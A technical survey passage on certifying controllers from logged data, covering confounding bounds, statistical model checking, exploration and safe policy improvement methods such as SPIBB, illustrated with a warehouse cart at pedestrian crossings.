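*Off-policy evaluation beyond overlap* (Khan, Saveski and Ugander, 2023) assumes smoothness, meaning that an action's average outcome can't change faster than a set rate between similar situations. It then computes the best and worst results this allows where the log has no data. Suppose the old cart went only when the nearest pedestrian was at least 5 metres away, and its collision risk at 5 metres was 0.2%. If the risk changes by at most 0.3 percentage points per metre, it is at most 0.5% at 4 metres and 1.1% at 2 metres. More logging makes the 0.2% estimate more precise, but it can't show whether the 0.3-point limit holds below 5 metres, where the cart never went.

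In two partly simulated tests, the bounds of Khan and colleagues were valid and tighter than those without the smoothness assumption.

### Actions chosen on information the log omits

An unobserved confounder is an unrecorded factor that influences both the logged action and its outcome, such as the presence of a person on the walkway in the earlier example of the human driver. That driver went only when the walkway was empty, but a more realistic driver sometimes fails to notice a person.

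As in that example, someone is present at one crossing in five, and going causes a collision 5% of the time when someone is present and never when the crossing is empty. The operator goes at 10% of the crossings where someone is present and at 60% of the empty crossings, waiting at the other 40% because of other traffic.

| | Walkway empty | Person present | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Crossings | 8,000 | 2,000 | 10,000 |
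| Operator goes | 4,800 | 200 | 5,000 |
| Collisions when the operator goes | 0 | 10 | 10 |
| Expected collisions if a controller always goes | 0 | 100 | 100 |

The log contains only the operator's totals, which are 10 collisions in 5,000 goes, a risk of 0.2% per go. For a controller that always goes, the true risk is 1%. The engineers would calculate a 3.9% chance of at least one collision over 20 crossings, when the actual chance is 18.2%. Their 95% upper bound on the risk of one go is 0.34% with this log. With a log 100 times as long and the same collision rate, the bound falls to 0.21%, even further below the true 1%.

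No statistical method can correct this using the log alone. The same log could come from a second warehouse where going causes a collision 0.2% of the time, whether or not anyone is present. Kausik, Lu and colleagues (2022) prove a general version in *Offline Policy Evaluation and Optimization under Confounding* by constructing two systems whose logs have identical distributions, although a new policy's total reward differs between them by 2εH. Here ε measures how strongly the hidden factor influences the logging policy, and H is the number of steps. Without a limit on that influence, the difference can approach H, the largest possible when each step earns between 0 and 1.

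*Confounding Robust Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Li, Zhang and Bareinboim, 2025) demonstrates the effect with the video game Pong. An expert program tended to hit the ball towards the centre only when its opponent was stuck in a corner. The researchers hid the opponent from the recorded images, which made centre shots look more effective than they were. Standard learning algorithms trained on these recordings didn't find an effective policy.

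### What bounds on hidden confounding offer

Engineers can still compute a valid bound if they assume the worst about every crossing where the operator chose differently. Li, Zhang and Bareinboim take this approach, and their algorithm did better than the standard one in all 12 Atari games they tested with both hidden information and confounding. At the crossings, the operator went half the time, with a risk of 0.2%, and the worst case for the other half is a certain collision. The upper bound on the risk of always going is therefore 0.5 × 0.2% + 0.5 × 100%, or 50.1%. This bound is correct for any hidden factor, but it is too high to certify that always going is safe.

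A tighter bound requires a limit on how strongly the hidden factor influences the operator. Bruns-Smith and Zhou (2023), in *Confounding-Robust Fitted-Q-Iteration under Observed Markovian Marginals*, state the limit in terms of odds, the probability of taking an action divided by the probability of not taking it. Knowing the hidden factor may change these odds by at most a factor of Λ in either direction. If π is the share of cases in a state where the operator took the action, and p the logged frequency of some next state, the true probability of that next state lies between

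[π + (1 − π)/Λ] · p and [π + Λ(1 − π)] · p.

These limits define an interval MDP, so robust value iteration can compute the bound. For the cart, the overall odds of going are 1 and the odds with a person present are 1/9, so the true Λ is 9. The following bounds assume an unlimited log. With a finite log, the engineers also have to allow for sampling error.

| Assumed limit Λ | Upper bound, one crossing | Upper bound, 20 crossings |
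|---|---|---|
| 1 (no hidden influence) | 0.2% | 3.9% |
| 2 | 0.3% | 5.8% |
| 4 | 0.5% | 9.5% |
| 9 | 1.0% | 18.2% |

We can't determine Λ from the log. Bruns-Smith and Zhou suggest comparing the hidden factor with recorded ones. In lung cancer prevention, for example, an unrecorded factor is very unlikely to matter more than whether the patient smokes. This reasoning is less reassuring for the cart, because the operator decides whether to go by looking at the walkway, so the missing fact may well be the most important one.

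The method also fails if the operator never goes when someone is present. The log then contains no collisions, and multiplying a frequency of zero by any finite factor still gives zero. The assumption that Λ is finite rules out such an operator.

Engineers can avoid committing to one value of Λ by reporting the value at which their conclusion would change, known as the design sensitivity. If the permitted risk is 0.5% per crossing, the design sensitivity for the cart is 4, so the certificate would be wrong for this operator. *Confounding-Robust Policy Evaluation in Infinite-Horizon Reinforcement Learning* (Kallus and Zhou, 2020) proves that, as the amount of confounded data grows, its estimated bounds converge to the tightest ones that the assumptions allow. The remaining range depends on the assumed limit, so more data can't narrow it.

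**Hidden factors that persist.** The formula above assumes that the hidden factor is memoryless: its value at each step depends only on the current recorded state. A pedestrian at one crossing may fit this assumption, but a busy shift doesn't, because it persists from one crossing to the next. Namkoong, Keramati and colleagues (2020) show in *Off-policy Policy Evaluation For Sequential Decisions Under Unobserved Confounding* how quickly small influences can add up. In a cart version of their example, half of the shifts are quiet and end well, and the other half are busy and end badly, whatever the driver does. The driver goes at 58.6% of crossings in quiet shifts and 41.4% in busy ones. Among logged runs in which the driver goes 20 times in a row, quiet shifts are 1,024 times as common as busy ones, so always going appears to end well 99.9% of the time, when the true figure is 50%.

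*A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) concludes that bounds which allow confounding at every decision become uninformative beyond a handful of steps. Bounds are more useful when only one known decision depends on hidden information. Namkoong and colleagues simulated sepsis treatment in which unrecorded illnesses influenced only the first decision about antibiotics. Using their bounds, they could still identify the better of two policies with a hidden influence of up to 5.6 on a similar odds scale, compared with 1.75 using a simpler method.

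A factor that stays the same for a whole run can be easier to handle. Kausik and colleagues group runs by their transition patterns, evaluate the new policy in each group and average the results. With enough sufficiently long runs, this gives the correct value if the groups behave differently enough to tell apart and the log covers the new policy in each group.

Bruns-Smith and Zhou propose testing whether earlier history helps predict the next state or action. A log passes if it doesn't. Under some further conditions, any confounders in a log that passes are memoryless. Such a log can still be confounded. For example, the walkway log would pass if people appeared independently at each crossing. If a log fails the test, engineers can add recent history to the state. For factors that persist throughout a run, Bruns-Smith and Zhou recommend recording more information instead.

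The confounding can be removed in systems where a recorded intermediate step carries the action's whole effect and the hidden factor doesn't influence that step directly. For example, the cart's drive might sometimes carry out the wrong command because of an electrical fault unrelated to pedestrians. The log would then contain crossings where the cart went although the operator had chosen to wait. *Off-Policy Confidence Interval Estimation with Confounded Markov Decision Process* (2022) uses an assumption of this kind to compute an ordinary confidence interval.

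A camera that records whether anyone is on the walkway would be a simpler solution. With that column added, the log of the original 10,000 crossings shows that the controller went 200 times with a person present, and 10 of those (5%) ended in a collision. Someone is present at 20% of crossings, so the estimated risk of always going is 1%.

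## How should data be gathered when actions can be chosen?

The docking cart needed about 314 million logged runs because the old controller chose its adjustments at random, even when the same choice had failed many times before. Engineers who choose the adjustments themselves can avoid repeating failed choices. At most three of the four adjustments fail at each of the ten stages, so the engineers know the whole sequence after at most 30 failed runs. Another 299 runs then give them the observations they need. The reduction is smaller for the cart on the walkways, but still large. Under the old policy, 2,795 more observations of going took about 140,000 crossings, while engineers who can tell the cart to go every time need only 2,795 crossings.

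### What engineers can sample and what they know

Kueffner and colleagues distinguish three kinds of access to a system.

| Access | What the engineers can do | Main limit |
|---|---|---|
| Direct sampling | Put the system in any state and try any action | On a real machine, this is rarely possible |
| Simulation | Start each run from the initial state and choose actions along the way | States that are hard to reach stay rare in the data |
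| Batch | Use a fixed set of past records | They can't choose which state-action pairs the records contain |

Despite its name, simulation access doesn't require a computer simulation. A real cart that returns to its starting point after each run also qualifies.

The engineers' prior knowledge matters too. In the grey-box setting, they know which next states are possible after each action, or at least how many there are. In the black-box setting, they know only p_min, a lower bound on every non-zero transition probability. Kueffner and colleagues describe how to move from black box to grey box by using part of the permitted error probability, for example half. For each state-action pair, the engineers compute a lower confidence limit on the probability of every next state seen so far. Once these limits add up to more than 1 − p_min, the engineers can rule out an unseen next state, because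 its probability would have to be below p_min. In both settings, they must also be able to observe the current state and know which actions are available there, because a single overlooked action could completely change the result.

### The sample-infer-solve loop

Statistical model checking estimates a reachability probability from runs of a system whose transition probabilities are unknown. For an MDP, most tools run the system and count how often each action leads to each next state. They use the counts to compute confidence intervals, which form an interval MDP, and then solve it for a lower and an upper value of the reachability probability. They repeat these steps until the two values are within a chosen distance ε.

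Ashok and colleagues developed the first practical algorithm of this kind for MDPs without a time limit. In one of their examples, an action leads to the goal or to a dead end with equal probability. Suppose five tries give one success and four dead ends. With a 10% error probability, Hoeffding's inequality allows a deviation of 0.48, so the probability of the dead end is at least 0.8 − 0.48 = 0.32, and the probability of reaching the goal is at most 0.68. After 500 tries, the lower and upper bounds on reaching the goal are about 0.45 and 0.55. An older algorithm that kept no model would have needed more than a billion steps before its first update.

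The tool also has to decide which actions to try. Agarwal, Guha and colleagues (2022), in *PAC Statistical Model Checking of Mean Payoff in Discrete- and Continuous-Time MDP*, explain that estimating every transition equally well wastes samples on transitions that hardly affect the answer. It also makes the tool wait for enough samples of the rarest transition, while its other estimates become more precise than necessary. The paper extends the loop to long-run average reward and concentrates the samples where better estimates help most.

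Guided sampling chooses the action with the highest upper value in each state. An upper value can be high because the action is good or because its next states are poorly known and the calculation counts all the undetermined probability as success. If the action is good, more samples raise its lower value. If not, they reduce its upper value and the tool moves on to another action. Suppose a cart's probability of reaching its dock is between 0.85 and 0.90 through aisle A, between 0.20 and 0.95 through B, and between 0.30 and 0.60 through C. The tool tries B first. It never needs a better estimate for C, which can't be the best aisle because its upper value is below A's lower value.

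For safety questions, the rule depends on what the engineers want to know. To find the lowest achievable risk, the tool chooses the action with the lowest lower limit on risk. In the walkway log, going has the lowest lower limit, zero, because it has no recorded collisions. To find the highest risk that any permitted controller could cause, the tool chooses the action with the highest upper limit on risk. Going also has the highest upper limit, because it has so few observations.

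Ashok and colleagues tested their algorithm on 16 benchmark problems for 30 minutes each. The gap between the lower and upper values fell below 0.1 on all 16 in the grey-box setting and on six in the black-box setting. On one model with 27,766 states, the grey-box version closed the gap almost completely after exploring only 7% of them. However, Kueffner and colleagues later found that the original code did not divide the error probability properly, so some of these gaps may be narrower than the stated confidence justifies.

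### Runs that can circle forever

Without a time limit, the upper value can get stuck above the true value. Suppose a cart can move back and forth between loading bays A and B. From A it can also try to reach the dock, and the attempt succeeds 60% of the time and otherwise ends the run. The true value is 0.6 in both bays. The calculation starts with an upper value of 1 for each bay. Each update sets B's upper value to A's, because moving to A is the only option from B, and sets A's to the larger of 0.6 and B's. Both upper values therefore stay at 1 however long the calculation runs.

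The two bays form an end component, a set of states in which a controller can keep a run forever and can reach any state from any other. Ashok and colleagues lower every upper value in the component to the value of its best exit, here 0.6. Another solution is to merge the component into a single state. Meggendorfer and colleagues point out that the exact probabilities inside the component don't matter, because a controller can eventually get from any state in it to any exit. They therefore allocate none of the permitted error to these probabilities. For a Mars rover model, this reduced the number of samples by a factor of about 1.6.

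The tool must first make sure that it hasn't overlooked an exit from the component. In the black-box setting, it tries each action that seems to stay inside the component until it would very probably have seen an exit, and p_min determines how many tries that takes. With a p_min of 0.1%, it takes 2,995 tries per action at 95% confidence. Missing an exit is especially dangerous when the target is an unsafe state, because a component that appears to have no exit gets a risk of zero. That is wrong if, for example, a rare fault can send the cart from a loading bay onto a walkway.

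### More precise bounds from the same samples

To turn counts into intervals, Meggendorfer and colleagues recommend either Clopper–Pearson or the Wilson score interval with a continuity correction. Replacing Hoeffding's inequality with either one reduced the samples needed to estimate every transition in their benchmark models by 17% to 31%. Budde, Hartmanns and colleagues (2024), in *Sound Statistical Model Checking for Probabilities and Expected Rewards*, note that the corrected Wilson interval can fall short of its stated confidence when the probability is close to 0 or 1. Clopper–Pearson doesn't have this problem, so it is the better choice for rare accidents such as collisions.

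Using the structure of the model saves far more samples. Engineers don't need to estimate the transition probabilities of a state that is certain to lead to the target or can't lead to it. Where one step always precedes another, they can estimate the probability of both together instead of each separately. Meggendorfer and colleagues computed an interval from a full dataset with the old method, then looked for the smallest part of the data from which their improved method gave an interval at least as narrow. Across nine reachability problems, the old method needed between 2 and 134 times as many samples. In the most extreme case, the improved method needed 455 samples and the old one needed 61,140.

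Engineers who only want to test one finished controller can skip the model and count how many complete runs fail. Budde and colleagues give the required number of runs as ln(2/δ)/(2ε²), regardless of how many states the system has. For an error of at most one percentage point (ε = 0.01) at 95% confidence (δ = 0.05), this is 18,445 runs. A learned model is more useful when engineers want to compare many controllers with the same data.

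### Why repeated checks break the guarantee

The loop stops when its interval is narrow enough, so the sample size depends on the data. This breaks the rule that analysts must fix the sample size in advance.

Suppose the permitted risk of collision is 1% per go and the true risk is exactly 1%, so any certificate that puts the risk below 1% is wrong. The engineers recompute a 95% upper limit after every go and stop as soon as it is below 1%. They can first stop after 299 goes if there have been no collisions, which has a probability of 5.0%. With one collision they can stop at 473 goes, and with two they can stop at 628. By those points, the probability of a false certificate has risen to 7.6% and 9.3%. If they keep testing without limit, it approaches 100%.

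This follows from the law of the iterated logarithm. For an event with probability p, the difference between its observed frequency and p comes close to

√(2p(1 − p) · ln ln n / n)

again and again, however large the number of samples n becomes. The width of an ordinary interval shrinks in proportion to 1/√n, without the factor ln ln n. This factor grows extremely slowly but has no upper limit, so the frequency eventually strays far enough for the interval to miss p, and it does so infinitely often.

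Kueffner and colleagues use this law to construct a case in which the loop always gives a wrong answer. A run reaches the goal if two steps succeed. The first succeeds with probability p and the second always does, but the tool knows neither probability. It samples the second step so rarely that the interval for that step stays at 0 to 1. The interval for the whole run then extends from 0 to the upper limit for the first step. If the engineers happen to request a width below p, the tool stops only when this upper limit has dropped below p, so the final interval doesn't contain the true value, which is p.

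The example is contrived, and Kueffner and colleagues could not find an existing tool based on Hoeffding's inequality that fails reliably, because Hoeffding's intervals are wide enough to hide the problem. For a probability of one half and 95% confidence, the expression above exceeds the interval only at e^40 samples, or about 2 × 10^17. Tighter intervals have less slack, so correcting for repeated checks matters more when a better estimator replaces Hoeffding's inequality. Budde and colleagues warn that recomputing a Clopper–Pearson interval after every run, and stopping once it is narrow enough, does not give the stated confidence.

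### Intervals that are valid at every check

One correction is to divide the permitted error among the checks. Ashok and colleagues assign half of it to the first check, a quarter to the second, and so on. The tenth check then gets only 0.005% if the total is 5%. Kueffner and colleagues prove that, if the checks are equally spaced, intervals computed this way never shrink to zero width, because the shrinking share of permitted error cancels the benefit of more data. Making the i-th check's share proportional to 1/i² can avoid this. Budde and colleagues describe another option, using part of the permitted error on a pilot sample and then setting the size of the main sample from the pilot's rough estimate.

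Engineers can also build a confidence sequence, which gives an interval after each run, with at least a 95% chance that all the intervals contain the true collision risk. They keep a score for every candidate risk q, starting at 1. Before each run, they forecast the probability of a collision from the earlier runs. After the run, they multiply each score by the probability the forecast gave to the outcome and divide it by the probability of that outcome under q. If q is the true risk, the expected score is always 1, and Ville's inequality implies that the score has at most a 5% chance of ever reaching 20. The engineers therefore discard every q whose score reaches 20, and the values that remain after each run form its interval.

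After the cart's 200 runs without a failure, the upper limit on its risk is 4.1% if the first forecast treats all risks between 0 and 1 as equally likely. A two-sided Clopper–Pearson interval with a fixed sample size has an upper limit of 1.83%. If the first forecast instead assumes an average risk of 1%, with the weight of 100 imaginary runs, the limit is 2.0%. Both forecast-based limits are valid whatever the true risk is, as long as the engineers fixed the forecasting rule before they saw the data. A poor first forecast only makes the interval wider.

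Kueffner and colleagues divide the permitted error among the state-action pairs and run a separate confidence sequence for each. Their tool can then update its values after every sample and use them to guide the next action. Their best method, ValueTest, directly tests which average values of the next state are compatible with the data. Because it doesn't compute an interval for each transition probability, it avoids dividing the error again among the possible next states.

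They compared 20 methods on 16 benchmark models, using the number of samples relative to the best method on each model.

| Method | Samples relative to the best method |
|---|---|
| ValueTest | 1.3 |
| Best version of the older loop, with the error divided among checks | 5.9 |
| Corrected version of the algorithm of Ashok and colleagues | 50 |

Kueffner and colleagues report that ValueTest needed on average 50 times fewer samples than the algorithm from 2019, but about 4.5 times fewer than the best version of the older loop. The models were of moderate size, and each run had a time limit of two minutes.

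### Exploring before the goal is known

Guided sampling concentrates on one question, so it leaves much of a system unexplored. If the engineers later change the task or redefine which states count as unsafe, they may need new data. *Adaptive Reward-Free Exploration* (2020) notes that designers often write reward functions by hand and may have to learn a new policy for each version.

*Reward-Free Exploration for Reinforcement Learning* (Jin, Simchowitz and colleagues, 2020) describes an algorithm that collects all its data before anyone chooses a reward. For each state and time step, the algorithm creates an artificial task with a reward of 1 for being in that state at that step and 0 otherwise. It runs a standard learning algorithm on this task and saves the policies tried during learning. It then repeatedly picks a saved policy at random, runs it with a random action in that policy's target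 state, and records the results.

"Reward-Free Exploration for Reinforcement Learning" proves that, with S states, A actions and a horizon of H steps, no policy visits a state-action pair more than 2SAH times as often as the data gathered by the paper's exploration method do, except in states that are almost impossible to reach. Outside those states, this limits the concentrability coefficient for every policy. For the docking task, with 11 states, four actions and ten steps, the limit is 880, while the coefficient for random logging is more than a million.

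The algorithm ignores any state that no policy can reach with probability above a small threshold τ, because such a state has little effect on the total reward. In a safety analysis, however, an ignored state might be the one the engineers want to avoid. They can still use the data if they add the probability of reaching any ignored state to the risk bound. With S states and H steps, that probability is at most SHτ over the whole run.

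Reward-free exploration, which aims to cover the whole environment, needs on the order of S²A/ε² runs for S states, A actions and error ε, compared with SA/ε² when the reward is known. These figures ignore factors that depend on the horizon. Jin and colleagues prove that the extra factor of S is unavoidable in general. With 10,000 states, reward-free exploration can take 10,000 times as many runs, so exploring separately for each goal takes fewer runs unless there are very many goals. *Reward-Free RL is No Harder Than Reward-Aware RL* (2022) shows that there is no such gap in the worst case for linear MDPs, where transition probabilities and rewards depend linearly on known features.

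A guarantee for every controller behind a filter concerns a single quantity, the highest risk that any permitted controller can cause. Guided sampling can search for this quantity directly, so the guarantee doesn't require reward-free exploration.

### Adding new runs to an old log

Engineers usually have some data already. Suppose a proof needs 2,500 samples each of waiting and going. Collecting them all from scratch would take 5,000 crossings. But the old log already has 9,800 waits and 200 goes, so 2,300 new goes are enough.

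Working out which data are missing and how to reach the relevant states is harder in systems with many states. Wagenmaker and Pacchiano developed the FTPEDEL algorithm for this problem. It starts with a large set of candidate policies. In each round, it identifies the state-action pairs that the remaining candidates visit but the existing data cover poorly, and chooses exploration policies that visit those pairs. It then estimates the value of each candidate and removes those clearly worse than the best. The next round repeats this with half the error tolerance.

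The coverage condition for verifiable learning determines how many new runs are needed. It requires less data on policies that are far from optimal. For a model with finitely many states, suppose the log contains N(s,a) samples of a state-action pair (s,a) at a given step, and the exploration policy visits that pair with probability w(s,a). After T new runs, the expected number of samples is N(s,a) + T·w(s,a). For each step, FTPEDEL needs roughly the smallest T for which some exploration policy makes these expected counts satisfy the condition, and the total number of new runs is the sum over steps. Wagenmaker and Pacchiano prove that no algorithm can guarantee a near-optimal policy with fewer new runs in every case, up to lower-order terms and factors that depend on the horizon.

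The paper also gives an example in which neither the log nor new runs alone work well. The first action leads to one of two states. In the first state, the actions are so similar that finding the best one takes on the order of 1/ε² samples, but the log already contains them. In the second state, the actions differ so much that a few samples of each would be enough, but the log contains only one of the three actions. Using only the log can lead to a loss on the order of √ε. Using only new runs requires on the order of 1/ε² of them, while FTPEDEL, which uses both, requires at most on the order of 1/ε^1.6. For ε = 0.01, ignoring constants, FTPEDEL needs at most about 1,600 new runs instead of 10,000.

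FTPEDEL is mainly a theoretical result because it has to go through a list of policies that grows exponentially with the horizon and the number of features. Wagenmaker and Pacchiano consider it infeasible for all but the smallest problems. However, other algorithms can also start with the logged counts and explore only what the log is missing.

The next states in the old log must also follow the system's current transition probabilities, given the recorded state and action. The log of the operator who looked for pedestrians before going violates this assumption. It has ten collisions in 5,000 goes, or 0.2%, while the true risk of always going is 1%. If the engineers tell the cart to go 500 times, whether or not anyone is on the walkway, they can expect five collisions. With that count, the new data alone would give the correct estimate of 1%, but pooling them with the old log would give 15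 collisions in 5,500 goes, or 0.27%. Choosing actions independently of hidden information avoids confounding in the new data, but pooling those data with a confounded log biases the estimate again.

### Exploring without causing accidents

Such an experiment could injure someone. Meggendorfer and colleagues assume that engineers may sample any part of the system, including unsafe states, and Kueffner and colleagues say that their method explicitly explores unsafe states. Guided sampling can increase this risk by seeking out actions that seem dangerous or are poorly understood.

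Starting from the cart's original log, the engineers might need about five collisions to prove that going is more dangerous than waiting. If the true risk of going is 1%, they can expect that many in 500 additional goes. The lower limit for going would then be 0.23%, just above the upper limit of 0.19% for waiting.

Engineers can avoid this by exploring in a simulator, where collisions are harmless and they can start from any state. They then have to assume that the simulator has the right transition probabilities in every state the new controller reaches. If the simulator uses a 0.5% collision risk for each crossing when the true risk is 1%, the estimated risk over 20 crossings will be about 9.5% instead of 18.2%, however many runs they simulate. They may be able to calculate braking distances accurately from physics, but not how often a pedestrian will step in front of the cart.

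Meggendorfer and colleagues and Kueffner and colleagues both refer to shielding for exploration on the real machine. The shield must be correct before the new data arrive, so it has to rely on old data or knowledge of the design. A strict shield can also prevent the engineers from learning anything new. If the permitted risk is 1% per crossing and the upper limit on the risk of going is 1.83%, the shield blocks every attempt that could lower this limit.

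A risk budget for the whole route is less restrictive. The 10% budget that allows four goes per route would produce 2,795 more goes in about 700 routes. If the early goes produced no collisions, the bound would fall and the shield could allow more goes per route. But the budget limits only the risk of each route, so if the true risk is 1% per go, the engineers can still expect about 28 collisions in 2,795 goes. Shielded exploration works best when the same shield will remain in place after deployment, because the engineers then don't need data on the actions it forbids.

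The engineers can also test in stages, such as first with foam dummies, then with trained staff and finally with ordinary pedestrians. To show that the risk is below 1% in every stage, with 95% confidence that all three bounds hold, they need 408 trials without a collision in each stage. They can stop a stage at its first collision, which limits the harm to one collision per stage. Abandoning a stage early cannot produce a false certificate, whereas stopping as soon as the result looks good can. But even a cart with a true risk of 0.1% would fail any given stage about a third of the time.

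Staged trials protect pedestrians only if the earlier stages resemble the later ones. A foam dummy doesn't hesitate or turn back, and staff who know about the trial may keep more distance than other people. An attendant with an emergency stop can prevent injuries, but the data don't show which interrupted goes would have ended in a collision. Counting every intervention as a collision keeps the bound valid, but if the attendant intervenes in 3% of goes, no amount of testing will bring the bound below 3%.

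## What can be promised relative to the old policy?

Trials on a real walkway can injure people, and a log may contain too little data to prove that a new controller's risk is below a fixed limit. Engineers can then aim for a weaker guarantee, measured against the old policy, which is already in use and whose performance its owners accept. Safe policy improvement means using the old policy's log to compute a new policy that, with high confidence, performs at most a set margin worse than the old one.

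Let ρ(π, M) be the expected total discounted reward of policy π in the MDP M. Let M* be the real system and π_b the logging policy, which researchers in this field call the baseline. A method for safe policy improvement must return a policy π such that

P(ρ(π, M*) ≥ ρ(π_b, M*) − ζ) ≥ 1 − δ,

where ζ is the permitted loss and δ the permitted error probability. The old policy always meets this condition, so a method can keep the promise by changing nothing. It can also keep the promise while making things worse. The old cart goes at 2% of crossings, which gives it a true collision risk of about 2.3% over 20 crossings. If the only reward is 1 for finishing the route without a collision, and there is no discounting, a margin of ζ = 0.1 lets the risk rise to 12.3%.

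### Comparing both policies in the same model

Let Ξ be the set of models that the data can't rule out. A simple test compares the new policy at its worst with the old policy at its best, and accepts π only if

min ρ(π, M) ≥ max ρ(π_b, M), each taken over all M in Ξ.

Petrik, Chow and Ghavamzadeh (2016), in *Safe Policy Improvement by Minimizing Robust Baseline Regret*, object that the two sides can use different models, although both policies would face the same real system. They instead look for the policy that maximizes

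min over M in Ξ of [ρ(π, M) − ρ(π_b, M)].

The negative of this difference is the robust baseline regret. Nature, the imaginary opponent, now has to choose one model for both policies.

In an example from the paper, both policies end up in the same poorly known state and take the same action there, for a reward between −10 and +10. The new policy earns 1 more on the way, so it is better by exactly 1 in every model. The simple test still rejects it, because it compares the new policy's worst case, −9, with the old policy's best case, +10. The old policy would also fail this test against itself, since its worst case is −10.

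Suppose, similarly, that the cart's new route has 19 crossings instead of 20, the cart waits at all of them on either route, and every crossing has the same risk. The 95% interval for the risk of a wait is 0.05% to 0.19%. The new route's risk could be as high as 3.5% and the old route's as low as 1.0%, so the simple test rejects the change. But in any single model, the new route's risk is lower by at least 0.05 percentage points because it has one fewer crossing.

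The best policy by this criterion may have to choose actions at random. Suppose two models remain plausible. One action beats the old policy by 1 in the first model and matches it in the second, and another action does the reverse. Neither action guarantees a gain, but choosing between them with a coin toss guarantees an average gain of 1/2.

Petrik and colleagues prove that the problem is NP-hard, so probably no algorithm solves every large case efficiently. Even finding the worst model for one fixed policy is NP-hard, because a change to a row that both policies use affects both values. The paper's practical algorithm assumes that the rows the old policy uses are known exactly. This removes the difficulty, since the old policy's value is then the same in every model. On a test problem that modelled customers of an online system, the algorithm improved on the old policy far more than other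 methods did when samples were scarce. But the assumption is hard to defend if the old policy takes every action at least occasionally, because every row is then treated as exact and the algorithm just optimizes the plug-in model.

### Copying the old policy where data are scarce

*Safe Policy Improvement with Baseline Bootstrapping* (Laroche, Trichelair and Tachet des Combes, 2019) presents SPIBB, an algorithm that limits where the new policy may differ from the old one. SPIBB counts how often each state-action pair occurs in the log. If the count is below a threshold N∧, the new policy takes that action in that state with the same probability as the old policy. In each state, the algorithm gives the remaining probability to whichever action has the highest value in the plug-in model among those that meet the threshold. It then recalculates the values for the changed policy and repeats the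 step until the policy stops changing.

The paper illustrates one such step with four actions, of which the log contains too few examples of A and D.

| Action | Estimated value | Enough data? | Old policy | SPIBB | Variant |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1 | No | 10% | 10% | 0% |
| B | 2 | Yes | 40% | 0% | 0% |
| C | 3 | Yes | 30% | 70% | 80% |
| D | 4 | No | 20% | 20% | 20% |

Action D looks best, but SPIBB doesn't take it more often than the old policy did because the estimate of its value is unreliable. The variant is also allowed to take a rarely logged action less often than the old policy did. The variant did better in most of the experiments, but Laroche and colleagues have no proof that it is safe.

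The proof for SPIBB treats the copied choices as part of the environment. After each free choice, a run may pass through several copied ones before the next free choice. Because the old policy produced the log, the log contains real samples of these stretches, at least N∧ for every free choice. If ε bounds the estimation error for each of them, a policy's value in the plug-in model is within 2εVmax/(1 − γ) of its true value, where Vmax is a bound on the absolute total reward. Applying this to both policies gives

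true gain ≥ gain in the plug-in model − 4εVmax/(1 − γ).

### How many samples the threshold requires

For a log that covers every pair well enough to need no copying, Laroche and colleagues give the threshold

N∧ = 8Vmax²/(ζ²(1 − γ)²) · ln(2|X||A|2^|X|/δ),

where |X| is the number of states and |A| the number of actions. Take a small grid with 25 states and four actions, with Vmax = 1, ζ = 0.1, γ = 0.95 and δ = 0.05. The first factor is 320,000 and the logarithm is 25.6, so each pair needs about 8.2 million samples, or 820 million for the whole grid. With copying, the error term in the proof is twice as large, which raises the threshold to 32.8 million unless a gain in the plug-in model makes up part of the difference.

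Researchers therefore choose the threshold by trial and error, often between 5 and 20 in these experiments. With N∧ = 20, the formula for the grid allows a loss of up to 128 minus the estimated gain, although the total reward can't exceed 1. The formal guarantee is then uninformative, and any evidence of safety has to come from experiments.

The cart's log contains 9,800 waits and 200 goes. With a threshold of 1,000, SPIBB copies the old policy's 2% probability of going. Waiting is the only free action, so it gets the remaining 98%, and the new policy is identical to the old one, even though always waiting would be slightly safer. With a threshold of 100, both actions are free, so SPIBB makes the same mistake as a search of the plug-in model and returns "always go". At the settings above, the formula requires a much higher threshold of 2.4 million samples per action, even for a model with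 only three states (at a crossing, collided and finished).

SPIBB is more useful for decisions where the old policy varied its choice. If the cart also chose between two aisles and the log had 5,000 trips through each, a threshold of 1,000 would let the new policy always take the faster aisle. It would still behave as before at the crossings.

### How the methods performed in experiments

Laroche and colleagues tested SPIBB on a 5×5 grid where a move goes in the intended direction 75% of the time. The old policy had a value of 0.4 and the best policy 0.6. They generated 100,000 datasets of each size and measured the average result and the average of the worst 1%. Optimizing the plug-in model improved on the old policy on average but fairly often produced catastrophic policies, sometimes even with very large datasets. Some actions appeared in the log only once or twice because the old policy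 rarely took them, and the plug-in model's estimates for a few of these were too high. A robust method that maximized the worst-case reward produced policies that stayed in the middle of the grid, where data were plentiful, instead of heading for the goal. The average of SPIBB's worst 1% stayed at or above the old policy's level, except with a low threshold and only ten logged runs.

On randomly generated MDPs with 50 states and a poor old policy, optimizing the plug-in model was safe and gave better results than SPIBB on small datasets. When the old policy was nearly optimal, only the SPIBB algorithms avoided serious losses in the worst 1% of cases.

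**A softer limit.** A fixed threshold treats 999 samples and none alike. Nadjahi, Laroche and Tachet des Combes (2019), in *Safe Policy Improvement with Soft Baseline Bootstrapping*, instead give each state x an error budget B:

Σ_a e(x,a) · |π(a|x) − π_b(a|x)| ≤ B.

Here e(x,a) is an error bound that shrinks with the square root of the pair's count, so changes to well-sampled actions use less of the budget. If the new policy is at least as good as the old one by a one-step comparison in every state of the plug-in model, its true loss relative to the old policy is at most B·Vmax/(1 − γ).

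For the three-state cart model, e is 0.234 for going and 0.033 for waiting. A budget of 0.005 guarantees a loss of at most 0.1 and lets the cart go 3.9% of the time, up from 2%. The algorithm would make this change because going looks safe in the log, and the true risk over 20 crossings would rise from 2.3% to 2.7%.

In experiments by Nadjahi and colleagues, the soft method beat SPIBB on average and in the worst cases. However, the simple guarantee covers only one round of improvement. The guarantee for the full algorithm needs a further assumption about how uncertainty changes from one step to the next, and later researchers found that this assumption rarely holds.

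**An unknown old policy.** SPIBB needs the old policy's action probabilities, and nobody can write these down for a human driver. Simão, Laroche and Tachet des Combes (2020), in *Safe Policy Improvement with an Estimated Baseline Policy*, estimate them from the frequencies in the log. This adds

(2Rmax/(1 − γ)) · √((3|X||A| + 4 ln(1/δ′))/(2N))

to the margin, where Rmax is the largest reward for one step, N the number of logged runs and 2δ′ an additional error probability. For the 25-state grid with Rmax = 1 and δ′ = 0.025, keeping this term below 0.1 takes about 25 million runs. Changing the threshold doesn't reduce it. If it did, engineers could take an empty log, claim that an optimal policy had produced it, and receive a guarantee.

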